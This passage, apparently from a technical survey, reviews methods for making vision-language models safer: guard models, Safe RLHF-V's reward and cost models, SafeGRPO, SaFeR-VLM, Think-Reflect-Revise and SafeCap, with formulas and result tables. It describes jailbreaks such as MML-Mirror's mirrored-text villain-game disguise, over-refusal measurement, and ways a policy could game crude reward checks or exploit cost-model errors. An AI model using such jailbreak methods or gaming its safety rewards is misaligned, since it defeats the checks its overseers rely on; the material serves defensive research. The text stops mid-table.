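GuardReasoner-Omni also shows more clearly what reinforcement learning added. After supervised training alone, the 7B guard averaged 85.35 on prompts and 71.81 on responses. GRPO raised these scores to 86.39 and 72.85, about one point each, and cut the average output from 280 tokens to 177. When Zhu, Liu and colleagues removed the length penalty, accuracy stayed about the same and the outputs remained at 280 tokens. On these figures, nearly all of the guard's accuracy comes from supervised training, and reinforcement learning mainly makes its reasoning about 37% shorter.

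That saving matters because a guard may have to check every request. OMNIGUARD, which covers the same four types of input and uses only supervised training, also writes out its reasons. Zhu, Wen and colleagues list the added delay among its limitations. Writing reasons raised its F1 scores by 1.2 to 2.1 points over training on labels alone, depending on the type of input. An operator with heavy traffic might reasonably choose the faster guard.

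A guard must also follow the operator's rules, which differ between platforms and countries. Zhu, Liu and colleagues call this an unsolved problem for GuardReasoner-Omni. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a family of multimodal guards that take the policy as part of their input, either as a list of categories or as detailed rules with exceptions. An operator can therefore change the rules by editing text, without training a new guard. The guards' reinforcement learning rewards both the safe-or-unsafe verdict and the choice of category.

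### The weakness that stays inside the model

Outside defences still face the objection from Dai and colleagues that these defences leave the VLM itself as easy to jailbreak as before. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) presents its training method as a move from safety as a "passive safeguard" to safety as part of the model's own reasoning.

Zhu, Wen and colleagues reply that training the VLM doesn't remove the weakness either. Jailbreaks that take little effort still work on models with extensive safety training, and each repair requires retraining the model. A developer can update a guard model separately and use it with several VLMs.

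The reply is persuasive for guards on a commercial API, where the user cannot switch off the filter. It is much weaker for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the guard. It also applies less well to BlueSuffix, which needs the VLM to act on its reminders. With BlueSuffix in place, the BAP attack succeeded 9.37% of the time on MiniGPT-4 but less than 0.5% on Gemini, so the protection depends partly on the VLM's existing safety training.

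Guard models avoid that dependence, but an image that misleads the VLM could also mislead the guard, particularly if both come from the same model family. GuardReasoner-VL is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, and it processes images with the same kind of encoder as the models it protects.

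## Training the model on learned scores for helpfulness and harm

A developer with a VLM's weights can train the VLM itself, but needs a way to reward whole answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's preferences. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the VLM using the reward model's scores as rewards.

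### Why one score is not enough

One argument for learned scores is that harm varies in degree. BlueSuffix's yes-or-no reward gives the same zero to a mild insult and to instructions for a weapon. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for text-only models, divides harm into three levels. Minor harm is brief, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and calls for professional or government intervention. Severe harm often affects whole groups and has lasting effects. Harm also depends on context, since the same question about a lock can be innocent beside one photograph and suspicious beside another. A person comparing two answers can consider both severity and context, while a rule-based reward depends on a label or rule fixed in advance.

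Ordinary RLHF asks annotators for a single overall preference, which forces them to weigh helpfulness against harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is complete and well organised, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. Annotators may disagree about which is better overall, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn that enough helpful detail makes up for the harm. *Safe RLHF* therefore collects two rankings of each pair of answers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier text dataset, also separated the two judgements.

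Ji, Hong and colleagues collected separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as a single overall ranking, and trained three text models on each kind. After training on separate rankings, the newest model beat its original version 92.5% of the time on harmlessness and 87.8% on helpfulness. With a single ranking, the rates were 86.8% and 82.5%. But the models with separate rankings were also trained with a different algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rankings.

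### BeaverTails-V: two judgements for each pair of answers

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended this approach to VLMs. Their dataset, BeaverTails-V, covers 20 categories of harm, from cybercrime to animal abuse. They built it in four stages:

1. They collected images with a search engine, using keywords from GPT-4, and filtered the results by hand.
2. A VLM wrote eight prompts for each image, from which they selected a varied set.
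3. Several VLMs answered about 32,000 prompts. For each prompt, they picked one answer at random and paired it with the answer least similar to it. They also mixed in refusals from another model, at a rate of 4%.
4. Annotation added a helpfulness preference, a safety preference and a severity label to the pairs.

Ji, Chen and colleagues justify this stage by citing evidence that GPT-4o matches human annotators, so GPT-4o seems to have done most of the annotation. The "human feedback" in the method's name is therefore partly a model's imitation of human judgement.

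They also argue that earlier datasets make too little use of images. To test this, they replaced each image with a blank one and compared attack success rates. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the real images raised the rate from 8.3% to 41.2% on BeaverTails-V, but only from 2.9% to 10.7% on the older SPA-VL. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the increase was 9.9 percentage points on BeaverTails-V and 11.8 on MM-SafetyBench, so BeaverTails-V's advantage depends on the model.

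### The reward model and the cost model

Two networks learn from these preferences. The reward model $R$ scores helpfulness, and the cost model $C$ scores harm. For a prompt $x$ (image and text), a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the reward model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the model assigns probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ to the annotator's choice.

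This loss depends only on differences, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. That is fine for ranking answers, but a limit on harm needs a fixed point at which harm begins. The cost model therefore has a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\big] - k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

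Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, and $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The second term, weighted by $k$, pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, so zero becomes the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Neither formula includes the severity labels, which Ji, Chen and colleagues use to train a separate guard model. The cost model therefore learns about degrees of harm only from the rankings, which show that one answer is worse than another but not by how much.

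### The limit and its multiplier

Dai, Pan and colleagues first wrote the training problem with a limit on every answer: maximise reward, subject to $C(x,y) \le 0$ for each answer the policy might give. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average instead. With $b$ for the limit, the problem is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le b$$

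where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and the averages run over training prompts and the policy's own answers. Ji, Chen and colleagues also state the limit for every answer and then optimise the average.

Write $J_R$ for the average reward and $J_C = \mathbb{E}[C] - b$ for the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit. The Lagrangian method combines them with a multiplier $\lambda$:

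$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[-J_R + \lambda J_C\big]$$

This is equivalent because, for any fixed policy, $\lambda$ is chosen to make the bracket as large as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, $J_C$ is positive and the bracket grows without bound as $\lambda$ increases. If the policy stays within the limit, the bracket is largest when $\lambda J_C = 0$, which leaves $-J_R$. A policy that minimises the result therefore has the highest average reward of all policies within the limit.

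In practice, training alternates between the two. PPO updates the policy using $R - \lambda C$, divided by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't make the updates too big. It also applies the usual drift penalty, and an extra supervised term helps preserve general skills. The multiplier then changes according to

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k \exp\big(\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed and a moving average of recent costs supplies $J_C$. When average cost is above the limit, the exponent is positive and $\lambda$ rises. When it is below, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero.

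In the training run that Ji, Chen and colleagues plot, the cost starts far above the limit and $\lambda$ climbs quickly to a preset maximum. Later, $\lambda$ oscillates while the cost hovers near the limit, then declines towards zero. Because $\lambda$ also appears in the formula's exponent, it grows very slowly when it is very small, so a policy that became harmful again late in training would receive little penalty at first.

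#### An invented example

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a locked bicycle and asks how to open the lock. Answer A explains how to force it, and answer B suggests taking proof of ownership to a locksmith.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | R − λC at λ = 0.5 | R − λC at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: explains how to force the lock | 3 | +1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| B: suggests a locksmith | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 3 |

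Training favours A at λ = 0.5 and B at λ = 2, with the switch at λ = 1, where both score 2. If the limit on average cost is zero and the policy gives answer A three times in four, the average cost is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. This exceeds the limit, so λ rises until training favours B. If the policy then gives A only one time in four, the average cost is −0.5 and λ falls again.

### Results on helpfulness and safety

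Ji, Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers and chose the more helpful one and the safer one, with no ties allowed. The starting model counts as 50% on both measures.

The comparison methods used one set of preferences at a time. Some runs used ordinary RLHF with PPO, and others used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. The table gives unweighted average win rates, in per cent, across the three models and three test sets (BeaverTails-V, MM-SafetyBench and SPA-VL).

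| Method | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 66.8 | 49.6 |
| DPO on safety | 46.7 | 72.9 |
| PPO on helpfulness | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| PPO on safety | 44.5 | 76.2 |
| Safe RLHF-V | 67.7 | 67.1 |

Safe RLHF-V gave the best balance between helpfulness and safety. Training on safety alone made the models safer than Safe RLHF-V did, but less helpful than they were before training. Two earlier RLHF methods, designed mainly to reduce false statements about images, did worse than Safe RLHF-V on both average helpfulness and average safety.

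Ji, Chen and colleagues report a 34.2% improvement in safety and a 34.3% improvement in helpfulness. These figures appear to be relative increases in the average win rate from the starting 50%. For example, a safety win rate of 67.1% is 34.2% higher than 50%. The figures do not mean that the models gave a third fewer harmful answers.

Safe RLHF-V beat PPO on helpfulness, even though helpfulness was PPO's own goal. This is odd because adding a limit can never raise the highest reward a policy could reach. Ji, Chen and colleagues suggest that the cost model narrows the policy's exploration and makes training more stable. GPT-4o's helpfulness ratings may also differ from the reward model's scores, in which case maximising the learned reward would not maximise the win rate.

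The advantage over DPO is also smaller on Qwen2-VL, where DPO on safety preferences alone beat the starting model on both measures in all three test sets. It averaged 57.8% on helpfulness and 75.5% on safety across those sets, while Safe RLHF-V averaged 64.1% and 71.7%. A developer who cared mostly about safety could reasonably choose DPO, which needs neither a cost model nor a multiplier.

#### A fixed multiplier

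A simpler way to combine the two scores is to keep $\lambda$ fixed. Ji, Chen and colleagues compared this with their adaptive method on Qwen2-VL, using several starting values of $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ fixed, the win rates rose and then fell as it increased, and the model produced gibberish at the extremes. With the adaptive method, both win rates ended near 70% for every starting value tested.

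This is good evidence that adaptation saves the developer from searching for the right weight, but weaker evidence that it beats a carefully chosen fixed weight. The developer must still choose the limit $b$, which sets how much harm is acceptable.

### Few real jailbreaks in the tests

Most of the test material consists of harmful questions about a related picture. In one example from BeaverTails-V, the image shows a laptop surrounded by padlocks and the user asks how to bypass the security measures shown. Ji, Chen and colleagues say they used jailbreak strategies when generating prompts, but the user in this example states the aim openly. MM-SafetyBench is closer to a jailbreak because it moves the harmful phrase into the image. None of the three sets tests pixel perturbations optimised against the trained model, or an attacker who adapts to it.

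The safety win rate also measures something different from the attack success rate. Under the judge's instructions, a plain refusal scores 0 for harmlessness, and only answers with detailed reasoning against the harm get the top scores of 2 and 3. In another published example, a user asks how to manipulate colleagues without being noticed. The original model refused, while the trained model called the behaviour unethical, gave advice on communication and empathy, and won on safety. That answer may well be better for the user, but the original model had not helped with the request either. Some of the safety gain could therefore come from fuller refusals rather than fewer successful attacks.

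The helpfulness win rate is a poor measure of over-refusal because these sets, unlike MOSSBench, contain mostly harmful requests, and the judge must ignore ethics when scoring helpfulness.

Ji, Chen and colleagues report attack success rates for their guard model, Beaver-Guard-V, which checks the VLM's answers and has the VLM retry those it flags as harmful. After five rounds, the rate fell from 50.2% to 28.1% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 32.6% to 24.9% on Qwen2-VL-7B. These reductions come from filtering, not reinforcement learning, and about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

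### What labels cost and how often the scorers err

Collecting separate preferences for helpfulness and harm means ranking every pair of answers twice and adding safety labels. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji, Hong and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators and used AI assistance to produce 166,800 preference comparisons. Dai, Pan and colleagues repeated the process three times, collecting new preferences on the updated model's answers in each round. Labelling with GPT-4o is much cheaper, but its mistakes then affect the reward.

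Ji, Chen and colleagues reply that the method doesn't need an impractical amount of data. They trained both scorers on samples of different sizes:

| Accuracy (%) | 5,000 pairs | 15,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking pairs | 82.2 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| Cost model, ranking pairs | 54.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 66.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |

With 5,000 pairs, the cost model ranked harm little better than chance. It improved greatly with 15,000, an amount Ji, Chen and colleagues consider acceptable in practice. Doubling the data to 30,000 pairs added only about one point to its ranking accuracy, so more examples of the same kind seem unlikely to remove the remaining errors. At its best, the cost model still ranked one pair in five wrongly and misclassified one answer in ten as safe or unsafe. Because training limits the estimated harm rather than the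 actual harm, a policy may learn to exploit these errors.

In work on text models, Ji, Hong and colleagues compared their cost model's scores with human safety grades and found that people began to call answers unsafe at a score of about zero. This gives some support for using zero as the boundary, but it does not show that the boundary holds for images or for answers unlike those in the training data.

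### An average can hide harmful answers

In the bicycle example, a policy that gives each answer half the time has an average cost of zero. It meets the limit even though half its answers explain how to force the lock. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". In its example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the very safe answer offsets the unsafe one. Rewarding fuller refusals could make this worse, because an especially good refusal can have a very negative cost.

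Peng and colleagues demonstrated the problem on text models. They began with a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit made it no safer. They then replaced $C$ in the penalty with $\max(C, 0)$, so that safe answers count as zero and cannot offset harmful ones. This reduced the number of unsafe answers in the same test.

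Dai, Pan and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They wanted to limit the harm in every answer, but limited the average instead because reinforcement learning could handle it. They also note that a developer can adjust the limit to control how likely harmful answers are. A stricter limit would help, but safe answers could still offset some harmful ones. Peng and colleagues agree that finding a policy that never gives unsafe answers is extremely hard, if not impossible. Their method penalises violations but does not guarantee that none remain.

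Other researchers have kept the cost model but changed how the limit on cost is set or enforced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal assurance that the finished model meets its limit, and proposes a test that the model must pass with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another variant that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

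A guarantee about the average harm score, even one that holds with high confidence, applies to prompts like those in the training or test data. If one prompt in 10,000 produces a dangerous answer, the average barely changes, but a jailbreaker searches for that prompt and can then use it repeatedly.

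## Training the model to reason about safety before it answers

Safe RLHF-V scores only the final answer, so a model can earn full reward for a refusal made for the wrong reason. For example, it might learn to refuse whenever an image contains a knife. It would then refuse to tell a cook how to sharpen one, and this habit would not stop it from answering a harmful request paired with a harmless photo.

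Since 2025, several groups have therefore rewarded text that the model writes before its final answer. Depending on the method, this text is a set of safety verdicts, the reasoning as a whole, a first answer that the model then revises, or a description of the image.

### The case for rewarding the reasoning

Some jailbreaks combine parts that look harmless separately. In one SIUO case, a user asks for a slogan to promote an extreme eating challenge, and *SaFeR-VLM* reports that GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote one. The request contains no forbidden word, but the challenge could harm someone who took it up. A model that works out the combined meaning of the picture and the text before answering has a chance of noticing the danger.

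Rong and colleagues argue that existing training gives models little guidance on how to reason about safety. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate reasoning text without checking whether the reasoning is correct. PPO and DPO, as normally used, evaluate the final answer, so a model can reach an acceptable answer through faulty reasoning that may fail on the next prompt.

Checking the reasoning also gives the policy more information. On a balanced training set, a policy that refuses at random will be right half the time. If it must also label the image, the text and their combination, three independent guesses would all be right only one time in eight.

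Training a model for general reasoning often weakens its safety, and the reasoning can itself contain harmful instructions. These risks are a reason to check what the model writes, though the check is only as reliable as the labels or judge it uses.

### SafeGRPO: comparing verdicts with labels

Rong and colleagues presented SafeGRPO at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference. The method's rewards come from rules and prepared labels, so training needs no learned scoring model.

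#### Three labels for each pair

The labels come from SafeTag-VL-3K, a set of about 3,000 image-text pairs. Rong and colleagues took the pairs from VLGuard and SPA-VL, and added 300 BeaverTails samples whose text they rendered in images. They used GPT-5 to score the image, the text and the combination from 0 (unsafe) to 10 (safe), with a confidence level for each score. They ignored the original safety labels because the source datasets define safety differently.

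Rong and colleagues converted scores from 0 to 3 to "unsafe" and scores from 7 to 10 to "safe". They discarded a pair if any of its three scores fell in between or if any confidence score was below 7. This removes many doubtful labels, but also the borderline requests that a model most needs to practise on. Volunteers checked a random sample of the labels and found close agreement with human judgement, although the paper gives no agreement rate.

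#### The five steps

A fixed prompt tells the model to reason in this order:

1. Describe the image.
2. Decide whether the image alone is safe.
3. Decide whether the text alone is safe.
4. Decide whether the two together could imply or lead to anything harmful.
5. Summarise the overall safety of the request and the possible causes of risk.

The model writes the verdicts from steps 2, 3 and 4 inside tags that a program can read. The prompt's instructions are to refuse politely and explain why if the combination is unsafe, and to help otherwise.

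#### The reward

The total reward combines a format check, a tag reward and a behaviour reward:

$$R = \mathbb{I}_{\text{format}}\times\big(0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behaviour}}\big)$$

$\mathbb{I}_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output contains all the tags in the right order followed by an answer, and 0 otherwise. The tag reward is

$$R_{\text{tag}} = r_c\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{r_v + r_t}{4}\right)$$

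where $r_c$, $r_v$ and $r_t$ stand for the verdicts on the combination, the image and the text. Each is 1 if the verdict matches its label and 0 if it doesn't, so a wrong verdict on the combination forfeits the whole tag reward. The behaviour reward is 1 if the verdict on the combination is right and the model also does what the label calls for, which means refusing an unsafe request or answering a safe one. Otherwise it is 0. The program recognises refusals by keywords such as "sorry" and "cannot", a crude test that a model may learn to satisfy without becoming safer.

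Here are the rewards for five possible outputs when the request is harmful:

| Verdicts | Final behaviour | Tag reward | Behaviour reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Refuses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Text wrong, others right | Refuses | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |
| All right | Complies | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Combination wrong | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combination wrong | Complies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model correctly refuses but gets the text verdict wrong, it loses only an eighth of the reward. This seems reasonable, since the text verdict matters less than the decision to refuse.

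The third and fourth rows are harder to justify. An output that labels the combination unsafe but then gives harmful help gets a reward of 0.5, while one that labels it safe but then refuses gets 0. In a group of eight with four outputs of each kind, the harmful answers would get an advantage of +1 and the refusals −1, so training would make the harmful answers more likely. Such groups should be uncommon, because the model is prompted to refuse after an unsafe verdict. Once most outputs get the full reward, a harmful answer also scores below the group's average, so training makes it less likely.

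#### Results

Rong and colleagues compared SafeGRPO with supervised training on VLGuard, supervised training on examples of safety reasoning (Think-in-Safety), and ECSO. ECSO needs no training and replaces a risky image with a written description so that the language model's own text safeguards can work. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking.

| Method | FigStep safety | SIUO safety | MOSSBench refusals (%) | General ability |
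|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 88.08 | 89.88 | 27.00 | 76.27 |
| VLGuard | 96.32 | 90.41 | 98.33 | 16.55 |
| Think-in-Safety | 98.40 | 91.31 | 68.67 | 58.74 |
| ECSO | 90.30 | 89.76 | 29.00 | 76.37 |
| SafeGRPO | 99.60 | 93.85 | 24.33 | 78.10 |

The safety figures are average grades from GPT-4o-mini, rescaled to 100, so 99.60 does not mean that 0.4% of the attacks succeeded. General ability is the average score on five tests of visual question answering and reasoning. VLGuard's figure is very low partly because the fine-tuned model often stopped answering in the required format.

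SafeGRPO's training set contains 300 images much like those in FigStep. SIUO is better evidence for the method than FigStep because it tests the combined meaning of image and text and supplied none of the training data. SafeGRPO raised the SIUO score by about 4 points for the 4B model and by nearly 8 for the 8B model, from 86.52 to 94.31. Supervised training on VLGuard raised the 4B model's score by only half a point.

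On MOSSBench's 300 queries, the fall from 27.00% to 24.33% amounts to eight fewer refusals, which could be chance. It matters more that SafeGRPO improved the safety scores without adding needless refusals, which neither supervised method managed.

#### What the ablation leaves open

Rong and colleagues tried the tag reward alone and the behaviour reward alone on the 8B model. Each variant scored noticeably lower than the full method on every safety benchmark, so both rewards contribute.

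This doesn't settle whether rewarding reasoning helps, because the behaviour reward already requires a correct verdict on the image and text combined. A cleaner test would reward only the decision to refuse or help and ignore all three verdicts. Another useful variant would reward the verdict on the image and text combined, but not the separate verdicts on each.

### SaFeR-VLM: scoring the reasoning and correcting unsafe outputs

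Three yes-or-no verdicts reveal little about how the model reached them. SaFeR-VLM gives the whole reasoning a graded score and lets the model correct an unsafe output before the training update.

#### Choosing unstable examples

The developers began with about 159,000 samples from SPA-VL, BeaverTails-V and the general dataset Align-Anything. Seven VLMs answered each sample three times, producing about 3.3 million responses. A reward model scored the reasoning and the answer in every response from 1 to 10.

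The average of these scores gives a sample's quality, $Q$. Its instability, $U$, measures how much the scores vary:

$$U = 0.4\,\mathrm{std}_{\text{within}} + 0.6\,\mathrm{std}_{\text{between}}$$

The first term is the spread among one model's three attempts, averaged over the models, and the second is the spread between the models' averages. The developers kept about 10,000 samples of moderate quality and fairly high instability as QI-Safe-10K. This selection suits GRPO, which learns only from groups with mixed rewards.

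The choice of training samples had a large effect on safety. On SIUO, a 7B model scored 62.70 for safety when trained on the chosen samples, 45.20 when trained on samples from a lower range of quality and instability scores, and 41.80 when trained on samples from a higher range. The developers didn't balance the chosen set by type or severity of harm, which they list as a limitation.

#### Reflection inside the sampled outputs

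For each training prompt, the policy writes five outputs, each with a reasoning section and an answer. The reward model first checks whether an output is safe and whether its reasoning scores above 3. An output that passes goes straight to scoring.

If an output fails, the policy explains what was unsafe about it. The policy then receives the original prompt, its failed output and this explanation, and writes a corrected response. The reward model scores the correction, and GRPO trains the policy on the explanation and correction together.

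That training sequence leaves out the failed output, so its words receive no negative advantage and the update doesn't directly discourage the policy from writing them again. A bad first attempt followed by an excellent correction can earn more reward than a mediocre safe answer. The policy's first answers can improve only indirectly, through practice at correction and through first attempts that passed immediately. But with this design, an unsafe output still leads to something worth reinforcing, even when every first attempt in the group is unsafe.

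#### The scores and penalties

The reward for each output is

$$R = r + a + \lambda_f f$$

Here $r$ is the score for the reasoning, $a$ is the score for the answer, $f$ checks the format, and $\lambda_f$ is the weight on $f$. The reward model computes $r$ and $a$ as weighted averages of its grades for several qualities, including logic, use of evidence, accuracy about the image and awareness of safety.

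It then deducts 2 to 4 points for vague or missing references to the image. If the output describes something that isn't there, it caps both scores at 4. If the output contains a contradiction, it caps the reasoning score at 3 and the answer score at 4. An output with scores of 8 and 9 would therefore drop to 4 and 4 for one invented object, even if its refusal were correct. These penalties matter for safety because a model that misreads the picture can't reliably judge what the picture and text mean together.

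The wording of the reward model's instructions strongly affected the results. On BeaverTails-V, the 3B model scored 39.07 for safety and 25.85 for helpfulness when trained with simpler instructions, compared with 78.81 and 85.25 when the instructions used weighted criteria. Its helpfulness score before any of this training was 58.39, so training with the simpler instructions made it much less helpful.

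#### Results

In the tests, GPT-4o-mini graded the reasoning and the answer separately on a safety scale from −3 to 3. The grading instructions reserve a 3 for an "ideal refusal" that explains the risks and offers safe alternatives, while a bare refusal gets 0. Only grades of 3 count towards the final safety score, which is the average of the share of reasoning sections and the share of answers that received one. A low score therefore does not mean that the model gave harmful help.

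Average safety across six benchmarks rose from 35.81 to 70.15 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 49.26 to 81.91 for the 7B version. Helpfulness also rose, from 48.25 to 78.97 for the 3B model and from 73.29 to 84.45 for the 7B. GPT-5-mini scored 75.44 for safety and 84.56 for helpfulness, so the 7B model was ahead on safety. That comparison favours the 7B model because it had learned from a judge to produce thorough, well-explained reasoning, whereas GPT-5-mini had not been prepared for the grading scale in this way.

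The 7B model also improved on tests where safety depends on the image and text together. Its score rose from 35.63 to 62.73 on SIUO and from 10.46 to 56.94 on MSS-Bench, which pairs requests with pictures of situations that make them safe or unsafe. Both scores remain far below its 93.36 on BeaverTails-V.

The ablation on the 3B model added one component at a time:

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness | SIUO safety |
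|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.81 | 48.25 | 11.68 |
| Answer reward | 58.56 | 71.21 | 32.63 |
| Reasoning reward | 57.66 | 71.40 | 32.63 |
| Both rewards | 63.83 | 75.16 | 36.23 |
| Both rewards and reflection | 70.15 | 78.97 | 41.92 |

Rewarding only the answer or only the reasoning produced most of the improvement, and the two worked about equally well. Adding the reasoning reward to the answer reward raised safety by another 5.3 points, and reflection raised it by 6.3 more.

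This is the most direct evidence here that rewarding reasoning helps, but half of the safety score is a grade for the reasoning itself. A reward for better reasoning would therefore raise the score even if the answers stayed the same. Separate figures for the answers would show how much they improved.

### Think-Reflect-Revise: rewarding a second answer

SaFeR-VLM uses correction to produce better training examples, while *Think-Reflect-Revise* (Weng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes correction a permanent part of how the model responds. The trained model thinks, writes an answer, criticises that answer against a safety policy, and writes a revised one, which is the only part the user sees.

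Their reason is that an attacker can disguise a harmful request more easily than the harmful answer. MML-Mirror, one of the attacks they tested, draws a harmful request as text in an image, mirrors the image and presents it as part of a video game about a villain. A model may not recognise that the request is harmful while decoding it, but once it has written out the instructions, the harm is visible in plain text.

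Shanghai AI Laboratory trained SafeWork-R1, a VLM, for safety with large-scale reinforcement learning. The model reasons only once before it answers. It responded safely to 93.2% of FigStep attacks but only 12.5% of MML-Mirror attacks.

#### What earns the reward

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, some about safety and some about general reasoning. A 72-billion-parameter VLM wrote the examples. For each safety example, it received a policy for the relevant type of harm. GPT-5 had drafted these policies and people had reviewed them. Weng and colleagues discarded an example if its revised answer was still unsafe or incorrect after five attempts.

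GRPO then rewards both answers. With $a_1$ for the first answer and $a_2$ for the revision, the safety reward is

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 0.3\,R_s(a_1) + 1.0\,R_s(a_2)$$

where a reward model sets $R_s$ to 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Two safe answers earn 1.3, an unsafe answer with a safe revision earns 1.0, and a safe answer that becomes unsafe earns 0.3. The policy therefore has a mild incentive to be safe at the first attempt and a strong one to repair its mistakes.

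The policy receives the full reward if its revised answer is safe, even if the criticism in its reflection is poor, because the reflection itself isn't graded. On general questions, the reward depends on correctness and helpfulness, and a simple refusal receives none.

#### Results and ablation

Across five benchmarks, the average share of safe responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 42.8% to 87.7%. The share rose from 30.8% to 76.2% on SIUO and from 6.5% to 97.0% on MML-Mirror. The model's average score on four tests of general ability went from 51.4 to 52.3.

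Supervised fine-tuning on MSR-Align, a dataset of safety reasoning, was the strongest baseline and averaged 77.1%. About four-fifths of the new method's lead over it comes from MML-Mirror. On the larger 32B model, MSR-Align scored slightly higher on SIUO (73.2% against 71.5%). Revision seems most valuable for disguised requests, and its advantage is less certain for requests that are harmful only when the image and text are read together.

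Weng and colleagues also found that fewer than 40% of the model's first answers to MML-Mirror attacks were safe, compared with over 90% of the revisions. Reflection therefore makes the answers much safer, but the model still writes a harmful answer to most of these attacks before correcting itself. An operator can hide that first answer from the user, but someone running the model on their own computer can read it.

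Across the three jailbreak tests in the ablation, the average safe rate was 43.9% for the original model, 81.6% with reinforcement learning alone, 90.2% with supervised fine-tuning alone, and about 99% with both. On MML-Mirror, reinforcement learning alone reached only 59.5%, while supervised fine-tuning alone reached 90.5%. The model therefore learned to revise mostly from the fine-tuning examples, and reinforcement learning made it do so more reliably. The ablation doesn't vary the 0.3 and 1.0 weights, so it doesn't show whether rewarding the first answer helps.

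### SafeCap: rewarding a useful caption

A VLM's text safeguards may detect the danger in an image if the model first describes the image in words. ECSO relies on this without extra training, but the description can leave out the detail that makes the image dangerous.

*SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the VLM to write better image captions. The VLM writes a caption, then answers the user in the same response. During training, a separate, frozen language model (Qwen3-4B) receives the caption and the user's question, but not the image, and writes its own answer.

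#### Two rewards and a format check

The caption reward is

$$R_{\text{cap}} = g \times u_c$$

A judge scores $u_c$ from 0 to 5 for how much concrete visual detail the caption contains. The value of $g$ is 1 if the VLM's answer and the frozen model's answer agree on safety, and 0 if they don't. They agree if both recognise a risk, or if neither does and neither gives unsafe advice. A long caption therefore earns nothing if it leads the frozen model to a different safety decision than the VLM's.

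Agreement does not guarantee correctness, since both models may miss the same danger. Neither the judge nor the frozen model receives the image, so an invented detail can also earn reward. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, but they read samples of the outputs during training and found no systematic invention.

The answer reward is

$$R_{\text{ans}} = u\,\gamma^{h}, \qquad \gamma = 0.35$$

where $u$ measures how well the answer meets the user's legitimate needs and $h$ measures how harmful it is, both from 0 to 5. An answer with $u = 4$ earns 4 if it is harmless, 1.4 at $h = 1$ and about 0.17 at $h = 3$.

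Ma and colleagues chose multiplication over the simpler $u - \beta h$ because subtraction can favour empty refusals. In their tests, subtraction gave higher safety scores when the model wrote captions, but it also led to lower scores on visual tasks and more refusals. On FigStep, the model refused 63.4% of the time with subtraction and 55.2% with multiplication.

The formula can give a harmful answer a higher reward than a refusal. A refusal that doesn't engage with the request gets $u = 0$, so its reward is 0. A fully detailed harmful answer with $u = 5$ and $h = 5$ gets 5 × 0.35⁵, or about 0.026. SafeCap normalises each reward within its group, so even this small gap can produce large advantages. If a group contained only these two kinds of answer in equal numbers, the answer reward would reinforce the harmful ones. A refusal that explains the problem avoids this, because it can score at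 least 1 for $u$.

#### Gains that depend on the starting point

Ma and colleagues trained small Qwen3.5 models on SPA-VL. The "Base" versions have not had the usual training to follow instructions. The table gives the average safety score on five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training, direct answer | Before training, with caption | After training, with caption |
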